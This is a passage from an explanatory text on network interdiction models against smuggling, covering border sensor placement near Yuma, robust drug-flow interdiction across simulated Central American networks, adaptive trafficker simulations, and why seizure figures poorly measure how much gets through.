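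The typical trafficker in the records is much less capable than the one in the sensor model. Physics Today reports that the agency describes most trafficking as opportunistic, with improvised planning and little technical skill, but notes a few cases in the past decade that seemed better organised. Planning for a well-informed smuggler still makes sense if the rare organised group is the main danger, but it may overstate the risk from other traffickers.

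Researchers can't estimate the evasion probability from the records, because the records include only incidents that governments discovered and reported, and nobody knows how many illegal sales succeeded.

### Border patrols near Yuma

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, applied the visible-sensor model to people entering the United States illegally near Yuma, Arizona. They were concerned that one of these people might be a terrorist, so the objective is the same as for nuclear material. They estimated the detection probability for four sets of measures:

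| Measures | Visible to the infiltrator | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| No improvements | – | 0.04 |
| One checkpoint, one remote observation post, two road patrols, one helicopter, and sensors on up to 15 road segments | yes | 0.07 |
| The same, with a second checkpoint | yes | 0.11 |
| One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks | no | 0.6 |

The second checkpoint adds 0.04 to the detection probability, more than all the measures in the second row combined. A measure may have little effect until another one blocks the route around it, as with the groups of border crossings.

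The figure of 0.6 is a short-run estimate, because it assumes that the infiltrator still takes the route that was safest before, unaware that the interdictor has put all the hidden measures there. Brown and colleagues expect infiltrators to catch on eventually, and suggest that the interdictor may then need a zero-sum game with mixed strategies. If infiltrators knew the odds, the same hidden measures could not catch more than 60% of them and would probably catch fewer.

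The detection probabilities on individual arcs are estimates from search theory. Brown and colleagues consider the absolute numbers questionable but the comparisons between plans plausible. They also treat detections on different arcs as independent.

### Drugs as a flow

Steinrauf's 1991 thesis and Wood's 1993 paper, which introduced the integer program for maximum-flow interdiction, appeared as interest in the drug trade was growing. Wood wrote that efforts to stop shipments of drugs and the chemicals used to make them along South American rivers and roads had revived research on network interdiction. In such a model, the source is a producing region and the sink is a market or port.

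Capacity is harder to define for drugs than for a railway. A single highway could carry far more cocaine than traffickers produce, so the limit on a route depends on their boats, aircraft, storage and contacts with local officials. Police can rarely close a road to drugs completely while leaving it open to other traffic, so an interdicted arc is more likely to be one that police watch closely than one that nobody can use.

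Washburn and Wood's hidden-inspection game, also designed for drug routes, needs no capacities because its payoff is the probability of detecting a single trip. If traffickers make many trips with equal loads, this probability is also the average share of the drugs the inspector stops. In the example network, one hidden inspector stops 20% of the drugs, while destroying s-a reduces the maximum flow by two thirds. The flow model gives a much larger effect because it assumes that the arc stays closed and that traffickers were already using the network's full capacity.

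### Planning without a map

Interdictors rarely know the trafficking network, let alone its capacities. Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti (2026), in *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics*, therefore looked for a plan that works on many possible networks. They started with a network of 156 places and 1,006 possible links, with Colombia as the source, Mexico as the sink and Central America in between. They also used estimates of trafficking volumes in 22 regions from the Consolidated Counterdrug Database, a US record of drug shipments and seizures. They generated each possible network as follows:

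1. Estimate the volume in each region without data from the volumes in neighbouring regions.
2. Remove all links above a chosen length, between 500 and 2,000 kilometres, then restore some of them at random, with shorter links more likely to return. Add links to nearby places wherever a place has too few or has lost its connection to the source or sink.
3. Give each link a small minimum flow, with some random variation.
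4. Use a linear program to find flows that match the regional volumes as closely as possible. Treat the flow on each link as its capacity.

Gupta and colleagues did this for 2,560 combinations of settings and kept the 230 networks whose regional flows differed from the recorded volumes by at most 50% on average. That is a loose fit, but a stricter limit would have left fewer networks to plan for.

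In the interdiction problem, the interdictor can close a limited number of places, all at the same cost, because there were no reliable data on costs. If F_i(S) is the greatest flow in network i after the interdictor closes the set of places S, the robust plan solves

min over S of max over i of F_i(S).

A single integer program can represent this problem, with a separate cut for each network and one set of interdiction choices that applies to all of them. With 230 networks, the program has about 574,000 variables and 1.08 million constraints.

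Closing the first few places reduced the flow sharply, and further closures had less effect. With a small budget, the best places to close varied widely between networks, so a plan made for one network could do badly on another. The robust plan, which had to close the same places in every network, performed well at small budgets, where its results fell within the range that separate plans for each network achieved. At large budgets, this restriction made it do worse than the separate plans.

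Some places appeared in the plans for many networks and budgets. Gupta and colleagues interpret them as bottlenecks that matter whatever the true network is. The plans also became more similar as the budget grew, partly because large plans have to overlap. If two plans each close 110 of the 154 places other than the source and sink, they must have at least 66 in common.

Including networks that fitted the data less well visibly changed the results when the budget allowed five closures, but made little difference when it allowed 110. Realistic simulated networks therefore matter most to an agency that can act in only a few places.

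Using current flows as capacities probably makes interdiction look too effective. Suppose two roads can each carry ten tonnes a month and each now carries five. The method gives each road a capacity of five, so closing one halves the modelled flow, although traffickers could move all ten tonnes onto the other. In a simulated network without loops, closing a place removes all the flow that passed through it. Harris and Ross avoided this problem with the Soviet railways by estimating capacities separately from traffic.

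The study uses the highest volume on record for each region, which could cause a similar error. If traffickers moved from one region to another, the two peaks come from different years, but the simulated networks treat both routes as busy at the same time.

### How traffickers change routes

In the sequential games, the evader can switch routes after an attack, but only to routes the interdictor already knows about. Traffickers can also open new routes. In the example, destroying s-a leaves a flow of 3 truckloads a day. If the evader then clears a new track from s to a with a capacity of 6, the flow returns to 9.

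Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) studied this process in Central America in *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*. They built NarcoLogic, an agent-based model in which simulated traffickers and interdiction forces make their own decisions and respond to each other. Gupta and her colleagues took their base network from this model. Magliocca's team used it to study whether trafficking spreads to new places because interdiction is done badly or because spreading is a natural response to interdiction.

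The simulation reproduced the cat-and-mouse pattern that earlier researchers had described, in which traffickers move in response to interdiction and interdiction forces follow them. It also produced realistic patterns of cocaine trafficking over time. These results support the second explanation, although the records used to check the model were incomplete and biased. If the explanation is right, closing a route may spread trafficking to more communities without reducing the total much.

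Smugglers don't always change routes, however. Allain (2016), in *An Evolving Asymmetric Game for Modeling Interdictor-Smuggler Problems*, notes that heavy attacks on the Ho Chi Minh trail during the Vietnam War failed to shift it, although practical alternatives existed. Some routes across the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan have been in use since the 1890s. He adds that smugglers quickly go around temporary outposts. So smugglers may often make a short detour around an obstacle but abandon a whole route only when it becomes unusable.

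Allain simulated a contest in which both sides learn about the network as they play. His first network had 16 nodes and 27 arcs, and each game lasted 20 rounds. The interdictor saw only the arcs near its sensors, remembered those it had seen, and had to estimate where the smuggler would go next. The smuggler avoided arcs with visible sensors and arcs where it had recently lost goods. New arcs became available to the smuggler as the game went on.

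In round 8, a new route opened. With two sensors, the 90th percentile of flow across games was as high as 20 to 24 units in that round. By round 10, the interdictor had adjusted and it had fallen to 4 units. Plans based on the old network can therefore fail suddenly. In this simulation the interdictor recovered quickly because it could move its sensors every round, but fixed detectors at a border would take much longer to move.

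The best mix of visible and hidden sensors depended on how many there were. With two or three sensors, making them all visible reduced the flow most, because this kept smugglers away from the best routes. With five, the best plan was to hide three and leave two visible to drive smugglers towards the hidden ones.

Knowing more of the network helped the interdictor little, as the share of arcs it discovered explained about 10% of the variation in the amount smuggled. Allain had also added an arc that the smuggler could never use, to test whether the interdictor would mistakenly place sensors there. The interdictor placed about 11% of its sensors on that arc.

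### Seizures and the amount that gets through

Agencies can count what they seize but not what they miss. If police seize ten tonnes of cocaine in a year, that might be 10% of 100 tonnes shipped or 20% of 50. A rise in seizures could mean that police have become more effective or that traffickers are shipping more.

Deterrence makes seizures even less informative. If traffickers cancel a shipment because of a visible checkpoint, the flow of drugs falls without a seizure. If they take another route instead, seizures at the checkpoint also fall, but the drugs still arrive.

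Allain's simulation records both the actual amount smuggled and the amount seized, and it shows how weak the connection between them can be. Across all games on the first network, the amount seized explained about 60% of the variation in the amount smuggled. Among games with three sensors, it explained only 23%, and when all three were visible, it explained none. The connection was strong when all the sensors were hidden, because hidden sensors worked mainly by catching shipments.

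An agency that judged its plans by the amount seized could therefore choose a worse one. With five sensors, hiding four instead of three increased the amount seized by about 10% but was slightly less effective at reducing the flow. These numbers come from an artificial network in which every detected shipment was destroyed, so they can't be used to estimate how misleading real seizure figures are. The effect of deterrence doesn't depend on the particular network or on detected shipments being destroyed.

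Seizure records also influence the models planners use to choose their next targets. A region where police seldom look will have few seizures and may seem to have little trafficking. If planners then send patrols to the regions with the most seizures, they will find more drugs there and learn little about the rest.

Drug prices can partly indicate whether a crackdown worked, because a fall in supply should push them up, as in Washburn's model of the shipper's market. But prices also respond to changes in demand and production, so a price rise after a crackdown does not by itself show that it worked.
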